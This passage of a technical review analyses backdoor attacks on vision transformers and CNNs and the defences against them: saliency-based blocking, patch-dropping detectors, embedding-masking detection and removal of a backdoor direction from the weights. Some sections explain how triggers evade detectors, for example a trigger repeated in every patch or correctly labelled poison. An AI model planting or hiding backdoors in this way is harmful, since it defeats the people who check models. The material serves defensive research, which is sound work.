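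The match is imperfect because the flower sat in the middle of the sign, where a saliency map is likely to have high values anyway, and Februus could remove a larger area than a 30-pixel square. But the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a CNN's architecture prevents saliency maps from locating a trigger.

The hidden-trigger attack may also directly cause heat outside the trigger. Its poisoned images have almost the same features as an image of a mountain bike with the trigger on it, including features of the bike. A classifier trained on them could learn to associate parts of the bike with "iPod", and a map for "iPod" would then correctly show some heat on the bike. In the 2022 version of the study by Subramanya and colleagues, one ResNet-50 map had some heat on the trigger, but the most heat was on the main object.

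Grad-CAM also runs on transformers, so it can be compared with rollout on the same model. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker (2025) applied both methods to four transformers fine-tuned on photographs of blood cells and ultrasound scans. They measured how fast the model's confidence fell as they removed the highest-scoring pixels first, and how fast it rose as they added those pixels first to a blank or blurred image. They conclude that Grad-CAM is better throughout, and that rollout gives scattered maps that also highlight background.

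Their numbers are more mixed. On blood cell images, ViT's removal score, where lower is better, was 0.60 with Grad-CAM and 0.42 with rollout, and the two methods tied on the score for adding pixels. Rollout won on both measures for Swin, while Grad-CAM was clearly better for the other two models. The choice of method can therefore change the result for a transformer, and which method does better depends on the model. These models had no backdoors, and the sharp bright spots that Subramanya and colleagues saw with rollout may be specific to triggers.

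Running Grad-CAM on their backdoored ViT would show how much of the gap comes from the method. Occlusion would give a fairer comparison. It covers one region at a time and measures how much the class score drops. It works the same way on any architecture, though it needs many more passes through the network.

### Covering the hottest region

In Subramanya and colleagues' experiments with region blocking, the defender classifies the image, computes the saliency map for the predicted class, and smooths the map by adding up the heat within a sliding window. The defender then covers the hottest window with a black 30 by 30 pixel square and classifies the altered image. This doesn't require retraining the model or knowing whether it has a backdoor, but each image requires two forward passes.

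| Network | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.6 | 59.0 | 55.0 | 49.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 66.7 | 55.4 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 34.8 | 37.2 |
| ViT-Base | 79.0 | 76.9 | 61.4 | 16.4 |
| PatchConv | 80.3 | 76.0 | 38.4 | 14.4 |
| CaiT | 81.7 | 74.2 | 81.6 | 31.0 |

ViT-Base's ASR fell for all ten pairs of classes, by 20 to 78 points. PatchConv's fell for nine pairs but rose from 18% to 36% for the tenth, in which the attacker wanted hot dogs classified as toy shops. The CaiT row may combine two different models, because its pre-defence figures changed between the 2022 and 2024 versions of the paper while its post-defence figures stayed the same.

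The defence also raised the share of triggered images that ViT-Base assigned to their true class from 21% to 66%. The model correctly classified 73% of clean images from the same classes with the same kind of block. Blocking therefore removed most of the trigger's effect, and most of the remaining errors would have occurred even without the trigger.

ResNet-50's ASR rose by 2.4 points, with a standard error of about 2.7 across the ten pairs, so the data are consistent with no effect. The largest rise was for mountain bikes, from 42% to 62%. Blocking also cut accuracy on clean mountain bikes from 74% to 38%. The block probably covered part of the bike and left the trigger visible, so the trigger had less evidence for the correct class to overcome.

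The black square covers only 1.8% of the image, yet it lowered clean accuracy by 10 to 13 points on the CNNs and by 2 on ViT-Base. Perhaps Grad-CAM is good at finding the parts of clean objects that a CNN relies on, or perhaps a black square anywhere would do as much damage to a CNN. A randomly placed block would distinguish these explanations, but Subramanya and colleagues tested one only on ViT-Base, under WaNet. SentiNet's pasting test suggests that a defender could avoid much of this loss by blocking only regions that also change the predictions on other images, which would leave ordinary images alone.

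### Block size and training with blocks

The defender has to guess how big the trigger is. Subramanya and colleagues varied the block from 10 to 70 pixels wide and found the lowest ASR at 30 pixels, the trigger's own size. Every block size gave a lower ASR than no defence, and accuracy on clean images of the source classes changed little. A 70-pixel block would cover the trigger at least as well as a 30-pixel one with the same centre, so its higher ASR is surprising. But the hottest window may be in a different place when the smoothing window is wider. A large block that misses the trigger also hides more of the bike, leaving less to compete with the trigger.

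To reduce the loss of clean accuracy, they also used blocking during training. They either replaced the region most responsible for the correct label with a black square (Attn Blocking) or removed the corresponding tokens (Token drop).

| ViT-Base, hidden trigger | Source-class accuracy before blocking (%) | Source-class accuracy after blocking (%) | ASR before blocking (%) | ASR after blocking (%) |
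|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.4 | 73.2 | 61.4 | 16.4 |
| Attn Blocking | 79.8 | 76.4 | 59.0 | 12.6 |
| Token drop | 88.3 | 82.7 | 42.0 | 8.0 |

Source-class accuracy is the accuracy on clean images from the class the attacker wants misclassified. Attn Blocking made little difference before the test-time block and lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by about 4 points after it. Subramanya and colleagues explain the benefit as regularisation, since a model must use more of the image when the region it relies on most is blocked during training.

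The Token drop figures look better but are suspect. With ten classes of 50 images each, averages must be multiples of 0.2%, but the paper gives 88.33% and 82.67%, which would fit six classes. The standard ViT-Base averages 88.3% on its six easiest source classes, so the 11-point gain in accuracy could come entirely from leaving out the harder ones. That would not explain the drop in ASR, because the standard model's ASR averages 70% on those six pairs, higher than its overall 61.4%. Results for all ten pairs would still be better.

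### Triggers without a location

WaNet warps the whole image, so a small block can remove only a small part of the trigger. On ViT-Base, blocking the saliency map's hottest region reduced the ASR from 41.8% to 36.0%, and blocking a random region reduced it to 39.6%. Each test used 500 images, so the attack succeeded on 18 fewer images with the hottest region blocked than with a random region blocked.

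Some of the remaining successes may not depend on the warp, because the WaNet model may have learned to assign some clean source-class images to the target class. It classified only 63% of clean source-class images correctly, compared with 77% for the hidden-trigger model, although its overall accuracy was slightly higher.

The same defence lowered ViT-Base's ASR on the blended Hello Kitty trigger from 86% to 65.2% over five pairs of classes, a much larger reduction than under WaNet. Some parts of the cartoon may matter more to the model than others, and a block over one of those parts would weaken the trigger. But this attack had no random-block control, so any black square might have had the same effect. The next section covers defences that remove patches at random and so don't need to locate the trigger.

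### Whether attention causes the misclassification

Region blocking works if the saliency map locates the trigger, regardless of how the trigger influences the prediction. Covering the trigger would disable a patch backdoor in a CNN just as well. The drop in ASR on ViT-Base therefore confirms that the map located the trigger, but not that the trigger worked by attracting attention.

The frozen backbone provides stronger evidence. Only the last layer learned from the poisoned data, so the trigger attracted just as much attention in the clean model, whose attack success rate was 0%. The backdoor therefore did not create the attention on the trigger, and that attention was not enough to cause the misclassification.

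Plain attention maps and plain rollout therefore cannot distinguish the two models either, but gradient rollout can, because its gradients depend on the last layer. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (Brocki, Binda and Chung, 2023) raises the same problem for transformers in general, where attention maps do not reflect the task that the classifier performs with the model's output. When the whole network trains on poisoned data, attention can change as well, and detectors that compare attention patterns across heads rely on such changes.

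Researchers have debated whether attention explains a language model's predictions. Abnar and Zuidema cite Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) against equating the two, and work by Wiegreffe and Pinter from the same year for the view that attention can still give plausible and meaningful interpretations. Abnar and Zuidema's own results support a position in between. They trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, and measured each word's importance by blanking it out and recording the change in the prediction. The rank correlation with these importance scores was 0.29 for last-layer attention and 0.71 for rollout. In a larger pre-trained model that classified the sentiment of sentences, attention and rollout both had correlations of about 0.1 with another importance measure, input gradients.

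Rollout also simplifies the model by assuming that half of every token comes from the residual connection and by ignoring the MLPs. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats "influence" in a rollout map as a property of the rollout calculation, not as a record of how the model's internal states evolved.

In CNNs too, a saliency map can highlight a region that did not cause the output. Chou and colleagues used gradients to find faint noise that, when spread over a whole image with no adversarial patch, gave almost the same Grad-CAM map as a patch would. Noise confined to a small region could move the heat only to places near that region. When they adjusted an adversarial patch to reduce its heat, it also fooled the network less often. For small triggers in CNNs, heat and influence on the output therefore seem to be linked, at least under this kind of manipulation.

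A direct test for transformers would be to run the backdoored ViT-Base on a mountain bike image containing the trigger, and limit the attention on each of the trigger's patches to that of an average patch. If the model still predicts "iPod", average attention carries enough information about the trigger for the last layer to detect it.

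## Dropping and shuffling image patches at random

Region blocking fails when the saliency map misses the trigger. A defender can avoid using a map by repeatedly removing or rearranging random parts of the image and checking whether the predicted class changes. This needs only the model's predicted labels, so it runs on any classifier. It works only if the predictions for triggered and clean images change differently, so it helps little with a classifier that relabels clean images whenever a patch is removed.

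### How much of an image a transformer can lose

Transformers tolerate missing patches well. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) hid random parts of ImageNet pictures. The best transformers still classified 60% of the pictures correctly with 80% of the content hidden. Naseer and colleagues argue that this tolerance does not come from relying on local texture, because transformers depend on texture less than CNNs do.

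*TransMix* (2021) repeats the test on transformers trained with a different recipe, dividing each image into the model's 14 by 14 grid and replacing randomly chosen cells with zeros. The image keeps its full size, so the transformer still receives 196 patch tokens, some of them blank, and a CNN can process the same image.

If a model's accuracy falls from about 80% to 60%, it has changed its answer on at least one image in five. A defender who wants clean images to keep their labels therefore has to remove far less than 80% of the patches.

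### Counting label changes

Doan and colleagues' detector uses two operations. PatchDrop divides the image into a grid of cells and blanks some of them at random. PatchShuffle rearranges all the cells at random. The cells need not match the transformer's patches. On an 8 by 8 grid, for example, each cell of a 224-pixel image is 28 pixels wide.

Let $F(x)$ be the label the model gives to image $x$, and let $R_d^{(t)}(x)$ be the image after the $t$-th random dropping. Over $T$ trials, the detector counts how often the label changes:

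$$F_d(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{F(R_d^{(t)}(x)) \neq F(x)\}.$$

It computes $F_s(x)$ in the same way for shuffling. The defender first computes both counts on fewer than 1,000 clean images and sets two thresholds, $k_d$ at the 90th percentile of the dropping counts and $k_s$ at the 10th percentile of the shuffling counts. The detector then flags an incoming image if $F_d(x) > k_d$ or $F_s(x) < k_s$, meaning that dropping patches changes its label unusually often or shuffling them changes it unusually rarely.

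Doan and colleagues found that dropping about 10% of the cells worked best, which on an 8 by 8 grid means 6 of 64. If a trigger fits in one cell, each trial removes it with probability 6/64, or 9.4%, and the label then usually returns to the true class. The chance that 20 trials all miss the trigger is $(1-0.094)^{20}$, or 14%, so for 86% of triggered images at least one trial removes the trigger and usually changes the label.

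The clean images determine whether one label change is enough to flag an image. If more than 90% of them never change label, $k_d$ is 0 and the detector catches the 86% of triggered images that change at least once. If $k_d$ is 1, it catches only the 57% that change at least twice. Running 50 trials instead of 20 raises the two figures to 99% and 95%, but also gives clean images more chances to change.

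Now suppose a less stable network relabels every clean image in 15% of the trials. The 90th percentile of the clean counts over 20 trials is then 5, and fewer than 1% of triggered images lose their one-cell trigger more than five times. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but would also flag most clean images. The trigger disappears equally often in any network, but the detector works better on transformers because they relabel clean images less often. The contrast is less sharp in practice because real images differ in how easily they change label.

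### Why distributed triggers call for shuffling

Dropping a few patches leaves most of a reflection trigger and most of the pictured object in place, so backdoored and clean images both tend to keep their predicted labels. Doan and colleagues dropped patches from images with ReFool's reflection trigger and found no consistent difference between transformers and CNNs.

Shuffling breaks up the object but leaves a piece of the reflection in every cell. On transformers, it lowered clean accuracy sharply and the ASR only slightly, at every cell size they tried. They suggest that transformers learn to recognise the trigger regardless of its arrangement. ReFool may encourage this because its reflections vary in layout. Triggered images therefore keep their label under shuffling more often than clean ones do, so the shuffling rule flags images with few label changes. The rule worked best on transformers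 when the cells were about the same size as the patches used in pre-training.

Shuffling also moves a patch trigger along with its cell. *PASTA* reports that bold triggers keep working in neighbouring patches of a ViT more reliably than faint ones do, so the shuffling rule might detect some bold triggers. It should detect fewer on a CNN, where a trigger's effect depends more on its position.

The shuffling rule never flags anything if more than 10% of clean images keep the same label under every shuffle. In that case $k_s$ is 0, and no image can have fewer than zero label changes.

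### Detection rates and false alarms

Doan and colleagues report the true positive rate and the true negative rate, the share of clean images that the detector lets through. The tables list the true positive rate and then the false positive rate, which is 100% minus the true negative rate.

| BadNets, detected / false alarms (%) | ViT | DeiT | VGG11 | ResNet-18 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1 / 0.5 | 91.9 / 3.8 | 88.1 / 37.1 | 88.8 / 10.7 | 90.0 / 12.3 |
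| GTSRB | 94.9 / 1.2 | 93.6 / 2.3 | 20.2 / 19.3 | 93.8 / 10.0 | 93.9 / 7.1 |
| TinyImageNet | 95.8 / 35.3 | 95.8 / 35.3 | 81.3 / 79.5 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.6 / 57.4 |

According to the paper's text, the detector falsely flags fewer than 3% of clean images for transformers and more than 10% for CNNs. The transformer figure does not hold on TinyImageNet, where the true negative rate for ViT was 64.75%, so the detector flagged more than a third of the clean images. The CNNs did worse, so the comparison still favours transformers, but a filter that rejects a third of legitimate images is not usable. Dropping patches also reduced ViT's clean accuracy more on TinyImageNet than on the other two datasets. With 200 classes and low-resolution images, more predictions are probably so uncertain that a few blank patches can change them.

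These false alarm rates also do not fit the thresholds in the description. At most 10% of clean images can exceed the 90th percentile of the clean counts, and at most 10% can fall below the 10th percentile of the others, so the two rules together should flag no more than about 20% of clean images if the calibration images resemble the test images. The rates in the table are 35%, 57% and 79%. The thresholds may have been lower in practice. In another experiment, Doan and colleagues set $k_d$ to 0, so a single change was enough to flag an image.

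The detection rates on CIFAR-10 are near 90%, probably because about a tenth of the triggered images already belong to the target class, as in the attack results. Removing the trigger leaves their labels unchanged, so the dropping rule cannot detect them. These images are harmless, so the detector may have caught nearly all the triggered images that could cause an error.

| ReFool, detected / false alarms (%) | ViT | DeiT | VGG11 | ResNet-18 | BiT |
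|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0 / 16.8 | 66.8 / 18.5 | 18.0 / 17.2 | 48.9 / 10.7 | 79.1 / 33.1 |
| GTSRB | 84.1 / 4.4 | 83.6 / 6.4 | 80.0 / 1.5 | 80.2 / 3.4 | 83.3 / 7.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 90.9 / 12.3 | 85.3 / 15.0 | 69.9 / 2.9 | 12.0 / 4.0 | 5.1 / 1.1 |

For the reflection trigger, the advantage of transformers depends on the dataset. On GTSRB, VGG11 and ResNet-18 had detection rates within about 4 points of ViT's, with fewer false alarms. On TinyImageNet, the detector flagged almost no images on BiT, triggered or clean, as would happen with a shuffling threshold at or near 0. A different threshold might have given a better result for BiT, so comparing the networks at one threshold each could be misleading. Plotting detection rate against false alarm rate for every network would avoid this problem.

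### Whether a CNN's backdoor survives dropping

Doan and colleagues also measured the ASR directly as they blanked more and more cells. The ASR of BadNets fell quickly on ViT. It stayed higher on the CNNs, and in several experiments it suddenly rose again when many cells were missing. Doan and colleagues suggest that CNNs, and the backdoors in them, rely on smaller regions of the image than ViT does.

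The paper's detection rates are evidence against the idea that triggered images keep their label on a CNN. The dropping rule would miss such images, but it caught about as many triggered images on ResNet-18 and BiT as on ViT, and slightly more on TinyImageNet. The exception is VGG11 on GTSRB, where the detection rate was barely above the false alarm rate. The evidence is not conclusive, because the rule may need only one or two label changes in many trials to flag an image. A CNN could predict the target class in most trials without the trigger, and the image could still be flagged.

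The suggestion also does not account for the late rise in the ASR. A network that relies on a small region gains nothing from doing so once that region is blank, and a one-cell trigger is missing from half of the images when half of the cells are blank. If the ASR is well above 50% at that point, the network must be assigning many images without the trigger to the target class. The blank cells could cause this, because they are uniform squares with sharp edges and BadNets has trained the network to respond to a uniform square. The network may also default to the target class when little of the image remains. Dropping cells from clean images and counting how many the network assigns to the target class would test this.

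Running the same attack on two encoders gives better evidence about architecture. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests Doan's detector against BadCLIP, a patch attack on CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. With a ViT as the image encoder, the detector caught 83.0% of triggered images with 26.8% false alarms. With a ResNet-50, it caught 63.1% with 31.8% false alarms. The detector did better on the ViT by both measures, but it did about as well on a ResNet-18 with a different backdoor, BadEncoder, catching 84.3% with 22.7% false alarms.

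### Cleaning the training data

The detector can also remove poisoned images before the final training run. Doan and colleagues trained each network for 50 epochs on data poisoned with BadNets, used it to flag training images, deleted the flagged images and trained again. They assumed no clean images were available for calibration, so they set $k_d$ to 0 and $k_s$ to $T$. Taken literally, the second setting flags every image that keeps its label in even one shuffle, which would include most of the clean data. They presumably used only the dropping rule.

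| Clean accuracy before / after cleaning (%) | ViT | DeiT | ResNet-18 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.9 / 98.9 | 98.8 / 98.7 | 96.8 / 92.3 | 98.5 / 97.1 |
| GTSRB | 98.7 / 98.4 | 98.6 / 98.0 | 98.9 / 96.6 | 98.7 / 96.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 86.5 / 85.6 | 87.8 / 88.8 | 68.7 / 64.8 | 81.0 / 72.3 |

The cleaning lowered the ASR to about the level of a clean model on both CNNs and transformers, except for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where it remained at 15.8%. The CNNs lost more clean accuracy than the transformers. BiT lost almost 9 points on TinyImageNet and ResNet-18 lost 4, probably because the detector also deleted many clean images. Doan and colleagues left VGG11 out of this comparison and report that its results were worse.

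ViT lost less than a point on TinyImageNet, although the detector had wrongly flagged 35% of the clean test images. One reason may be that a pre-trained ViT needs few images for fine-tuning. Another is that after 50 epochs a network is more certain about its training images than about new ones, so dropping patches should change its predictions for fewer of them. False alarms therefore matter much less when cleaning a training set than when filtering live traffic, where each one affects a user.

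### The dispute over BadViT

Yuan and colleagues report that PatchDrop cannot detect BadViT, their attack with an optimised trigger that fills one image patch. They set the detection threshold on 1,000 clean images, then tested the detector on 500 clean and 500 triggered images with different drop rates and numbers of trials.

| Drop rate | 10 trials: TPR / "TNR" (%) | 50 trials: TPR / "TNR" (%) | 100 trials: TPR / "TNR" (%) |
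|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70.9 / 70.7 | 98.4 / 98.0 | 99.6 / 99.6 |
| 2% | 49.1 / 47.9 | 85.2 / 86.2 | 89.6 / 88.6 |
| 5% | 23.0 / 25.9 | 37.5 / 40.3 | 35.9 / 38.1 |
| 10% | 12.8 / 15.0 | 12.4 / 17.2 | 15.0 / 17.4 |

If "TNR" means the true negative rate, the top right cell describes a nearly perfect detector that catches 99.6% of triggered images and lets 99.6% of clean ones through. But Yuan and colleagues write that the detector flags almost as many clean images as triggered ones, so they treat the column as a false positive rate. The confusion may come from Doan and colleagues, who define the true negative rate correctly in their text but call it the rate of wrongly detected clean samples in a figure caption.

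The numbers support Yuan and colleagues' reading. The two columns differ by at most 5 points in all twelve cells, as expected if the detector cannot tell clean images from triggered ones. Under the usual meaning, the detector would be almost perfect at a 1% drop rate, but at 10% it would flag over 80% of clean images and about 15% of triggered ones, which is hard to explain.

The probability of removing the trigger also rules out near-perfect detection. A 1% drop rate blanks about 2 of 196 patches, so 10 trials would remove the trigger at least once from only about 10% of images. The detector flagged 71%. Even after 100 trials at this rate, about a third of the triggered images would have kept the trigger in every trial. At a 10% drop rate, 100 trials remove it at least once from practically every image, but the detector flagged only 15%. The detection rate therefore falls as the trigger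 is removed more often, when the method should make it rise.

The table shows a failure, but probably not of the detector that Doan and colleagues describe. Their threshold would flag about 10% of clean images at any drop rate, so a false alarm rate of 99.6% means Yuan and colleagues set the threshold differently. They don't say which percentile they used. There is also no apparent reason for the trigger to escape detection, since dropping removes an optimised patch as easily as a white square.

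*DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Doan's detector on BadViT again, as a baseline for a detector that uses attention weights. The backdoor was in a DeiT-T fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of objects in about a hundred categories. Doan's detector caught 90.6% of the triggered images and wrongly flagged 18.4% of the clean ones. Its AUC, the probability that a random triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, was 0.89, where 0.5 is chance.

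PatchDrop can thus find BadViT's trigger, but it raises many false alarms. The test set had 458 triggered and 8,686 clean images, so the detector raised about 415 correct alarms and 1,600 false ones. In almost any real use, fewer than one image in twenty would carry a trigger, and an even larger share of the alarms would be false.

### A trigger in every patch

An attacker can defeat both dropping and shuffling by repeating the trigger in every patch. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Robustness of Visual State Space model against Backdoor Attacks*, tested this on Vim, which cuts the image into patches as a ViT does but replaces attention with a running memory that it updates patch by patch. On ImageNet, they compared a trigger that changes a single pixel in each patch with a BadNets patch and a blended Hello Kitty picture, blanking 20% of the patches or shuffling all of them.

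| ASR on Vim (%) | No processing | 20% of patches dropped | Patches shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.2 | 38.8 | 80.8 |
| Blended picture | 86.4 | 36.6 | 47.7 |
| One pixel in every patch | 97.9 | 94.1 | 93.1 |

The repeated pixel still worked as a trigger because every remaining patch contains a copy. The other two rows are harder to interpret. Dropping 20% of the patches should remove a one-patch trigger from 20% of images, not 60%, and should hardly affect a blended picture. Clean accuracy also rose slightly after dropping for both attacks, by 1 point for BadNets. Lee and colleagues present the processing as a step applied to the images before training. If the model was trained on images with missing patches, the table shows how well a backdoor forms under those conditions and is weaker evidence of how well an existing backdoor survives them.

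Doan's detector may also detect a trigger that survives shuffling, because its shuffling rule flags images that keep their labels. On Vim, though, shuffling lowered clean accuracy only from 75–77% to 66%. Many clean images therefore keep their labels too, so the rule would do little to separate them from triggered ones. It should work better on a model whose predictions on clean images change more under shuffling.

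### Masking an image step by step

Doan's detector runs independent trials, each of which removes a few patches from the full image. *BackdoorIDS* instead masks one patch after another, in random order, and tracks the image's embedding as more of the image is hidden. The embedding is the vector that an image encoder produces before any classification, so the method also works on encoders that have no classifier.

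The method relies on how the embedding changes as patches are masked. For a clean image, each masked patch shifts the embedding a little. For a triggered image, the trigger determines almost the whole embedding, so masking other patches hardly matters until enough of the trigger is gone. The embedding then jumps close to that of the underlying image. Huang and colleagues attribute this to attention, which stays on the trigger while the trigger still works and then returns to the rest of the image.

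The method divides the image into 256 cells and uses only the first three quarters of the masking sequence, because even clean images change a lot late in the sequence. It multiplies the average cosine distance $\tilde{P}$ between the first five embeddings by a constant $s$ to get a radius. It then clusters all the embeddings with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points lying within a given radius of each other, and classifies the image as triggered if it finds more than one cluster, and as clean otherwise. For a triggered image, the first five embeddings are nearly identical, so the radius is tiny and the jump splits the sequence into separate clusters.

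The method needs no clean images for calibration, but the defender has to choose $s$. Huang and colleagues used 5 for ResNets trained from scratch and 50 for large pre-trained models such as CLIP. A defender with only one suspicious image and an unfamiliar encoder would need to know which value to use, although the detection rate changed little over a fairly wide range of $s$.

*DetectViT* compares the method with Doan's detector on nine attacks, all against transformers.

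| Attack | What is special about it | Doan's detector: detected / false alarms (%) | BackdoorIDS: detected / false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | optimised patch | 90.6 / 18.4 | 80.8 / 9.7 |
| TrojViT | several patches, backdoor in the classifier | 87.6 / 21.4 | 5.0 / 10.8 |
| BadCLIP | optimised patch on CLIP | 87.0 / 26.8 | 93.2 / 16.9 |
| BadVision | optimised distributed trigger, captioning model | not applicable | 96.0 / 16.0 |
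| BadEncoder | patch, self-supervised encoder | 85.4 / 21.6 | 96.0 / 17.1 |
| DRUPE | as BadEncoder, with disguised embeddings | 76.0 / 23.7 | 95.1 / 22.1 |
| Low-Frequency | trigger set in the image's frequencies | 100.0 / 17.1 | 0.0 / 26.0 |
| Label-Consistent | correctly labelled poison | 0.0 / 20.2 | 14.6 / 25.5 |
| Blended-Optimized | optimised distributed trigger on CLIP | 88.2 / 20.9 | 45.0 / 12.8 |

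Doan's detector caught 100% of the low-frequency triggers but none of the Label-Consistent ones, where its AUC of 0.47 was no better than chance. It raised false alarms on 17 to 27% of clean images, close to the 20% expected from its two thresholds. The detector relies on changes in the class label, so it does not apply to BadVision, which attacks a model that writes captions.

BackdoorIDS failed when the embedding showed no sign of the trigger. TrojViT puts its backdoor in the classifier, after the embedding, so BackdoorIDS caught only 5% of those images. It also caught none of the low-frequency triggers, which, according to DetectViT, leave the embedding almost unchanged. Neither detector is reliable against correctly labelled poison, which is an easy attack for someone who can add images to a training set.

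The 80.8% detection rate on BadViT may partly reflect the masking schedule. The 16-by-16-pixel trigger is in the corner of the image, so about three quarters of it falls in one of the method's 14-pixel cells. A quarter of the time, that cell is masked in the last quarter of the order, which the detector ignores. About 75% of triggered images would then show a jump, and a few more would be flagged by chance. Larger triggers cover several cells, some of which are nearly always masked before the last quarter. The 93.2% detection rate for BadCLIP's 32-pixel trigger is consistent with this.

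In the original study, which also covered CNNs, BackdoorIDS detected 83 to 97% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 17 to 28% of clean ones. The detection rate was lowest for DRUPE on a ResNet-34, where BackdoorIDS missed 109 triggered images. Huang and colleagues found that the backdoor worked on only about half of these, compared with 90% of the detected ones, so only 7.6% of the triggered images in this test both escaped detection and reached the target class.

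Clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 56.0% for DRUPE, and from 61.4% to 46.9% for BadCLIP on the ViT, when every flagged image counted as an error, as it would for a user. A coarser grid improves the trade-off between false alarms and detection. With 64 cells instead of 256, false alarms on the BadCLIP ViT dropped from 25.8% to 6.7%, while detection dropped from 95.8% to 86.4%. According to Huang and colleagues, larger cells change the embedding of a clean image less abruptly from step to step, but are more likely to cover the trigger within the first few steps, which enlarges the radius.

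JPEG compression can also disable the method, which detected no triggers on the BadCLIP ViT once the quality setting fell below 40. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of fine detail in high-resolution images. For BadEncoder, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, detection declined slightly at a quality of 20, mostly because the trigger no longer worked.

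## Interventions on activations and weights

Blocking or dropping parts of an image can show that a trigger changes the prediction, but not where in the network this happens. To locate the change, an experimenter has to edit the network, for example by adding a vector to its activations or deleting one from its weights, and check whether the backdoor switches on or off. Karayalçin and colleagues did this with 33 backdoored vision transformers. They adapted a method from language model research, where Arditi and colleagues had found in 2024 that a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses a request.

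### Computing the backdoor direction

Karayalçin and colleagues took ready-made ViT-Base models from *BackdoorBench*, so their own training choices could not affect the results. The models cover BadNets, the blended picture, WaNet and four other attacks. TrojanNN uses a patch trigger, SSBA adds a faint pattern that differs from image to image, BPP reduces the number of colour levels, and InputAware generates a separate trigger for each image.

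The 48 models cover six attacks on CIFAR-10, seven on CIFAR-100 and three on TinyImageNet, each at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The main results include only the 33 models with an ASR of at least 90%. This excludes every BadNets model on CIFAR-100, whose ASRs were 39.5%, 78.7% and 85.8%.

To find the direction, they made pairs of images $(x, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is $x$ with the trigger added. They ran both through the model, subtracted the activations at layer $l$ and averaged the differences over all pairs:

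$$r^l = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{pair}}|}\sum_{(x,x_t)} \left(x_t^l - x^l\right).$$

Both images in a pair show the same dog or truck, so the difference contains only what the trigger changed. Averaging removes most of what depends on the particular photograph. One version of $r^l$ uses only the [CLS] token and has 768 entries. The other concatenates all 197 tokens and has about 151,000 entries.

### Steering

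In positive steering, the experimenter adds $r^l$ to the activations of clean images at layer $l$ and counts how many the model then assigns to the target class. In negative steering, the experimenter subtracts $r^l$ from the activations of triggered images and counts how many return to their true class, which is called recovered accuracy. Karayalçin and colleagues summarised each model by the layer where the sum of these two scores rose most from the previous layer. That layer may not have the highest scores, so the table may understate the effect of steering.

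| | Models | Clean images sent to the target class, [CLS] vector (%) | Same, all-token vector (%) | Triggered images returned to true class, [CLS] vector (%) | Same, all-token vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 59.3 | 96.5 | 22.8 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 62.1 | 87.5 | 19.7 | 39.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 8 | 89.0 | 99.5 | 21.6 | 51.9 |
| All | 33 | 67.6 | 93.7 | 21.3 | 53.8 |

For comparison, the real trigger sent 97.7% of images to the target class, and without steering only 2.1% of triggered images got their true label. The all-token vector therefore reproduces the trigger's effect almost perfectly, while the [CLS] vector works on about two thirds of the images. Karayalçin and colleagues point out that steering is sensitive to settings such as the strength of the added vector, and that they did not tune these settings.

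The [CLS] vector was much better at switching the backdoor on than off, which would make sense if the trigger overwrites the [CLS] token instead of adding something to it. Suppose that, late in the network, every triggered image has a [CLS] token near the same point $c$. If $\bar h$ is the average [CLS] token of clean images, the backdoor direction is $c - \bar h$. Adding it to the token $h$ of a clean dog image gives $c + (h - \bar h)$, which is close to $c$ but still contains the evidence for "dog", so the backdoor fails on some images. Subtracting it from the token of a triggered dog image gives roughly $\bar h$, the average of all clean images, which contains no evidence for "dog". If the trigger added a constant vector, steering would work equally well in both directions.

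### Removing the direction from the weights

Steering changes activations during one run of the model. The other intervention permanently changes the weights so that the model can no longer write anything along the backdoor direction. With $\hat r$ as the chosen direction, scaled to length 1, each affected matrix $W$ becomes

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r \hat r^{\top} W.$$

Suppose $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a layer would have written the vector $(2, 1)$. Its component along $\hat r$ is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. The new matrix subtracts $2\hat r$ and writes $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to $\hat r$.

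The edit has to cover every matrix that writes to the residual stream. ViT-Base has 25 of these, two in each of its 12 layers (the attention and MLP output matrices) and one that turns image patches into tokens. Karayalçin and colleagues edited all of them. The position embeddings and the initial [CLS] vector may still have a component along $\hat r$, but they are the same for every image and so cannot carry information about a trigger. The formula takes a vector with 768 entries, so it presumably uses the [CLS] version of the direction, even though the all-token version did better in steering. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) also applies this edit to backdoored language models.

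| | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Recovered accuracy after (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6 | 0.3 | 84.6 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.9 | 15.9 | 51.4 | 78.6 | 78.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 99.0 | 1.3 | 56.4 | 70.7 | 70.4 |
| All | 97.7 | 6.7 | 64.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 |

The edit nearly eliminated the backdoor and reduced clean accuracy by less than a point on average. It also recovered the true label far more often than steering did, probably because it acts in every layer, before the trigger can overwrite anything. Recovered accuracy is still 17 points below clean accuracy. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of this gap to the trigger, which distorts the image.

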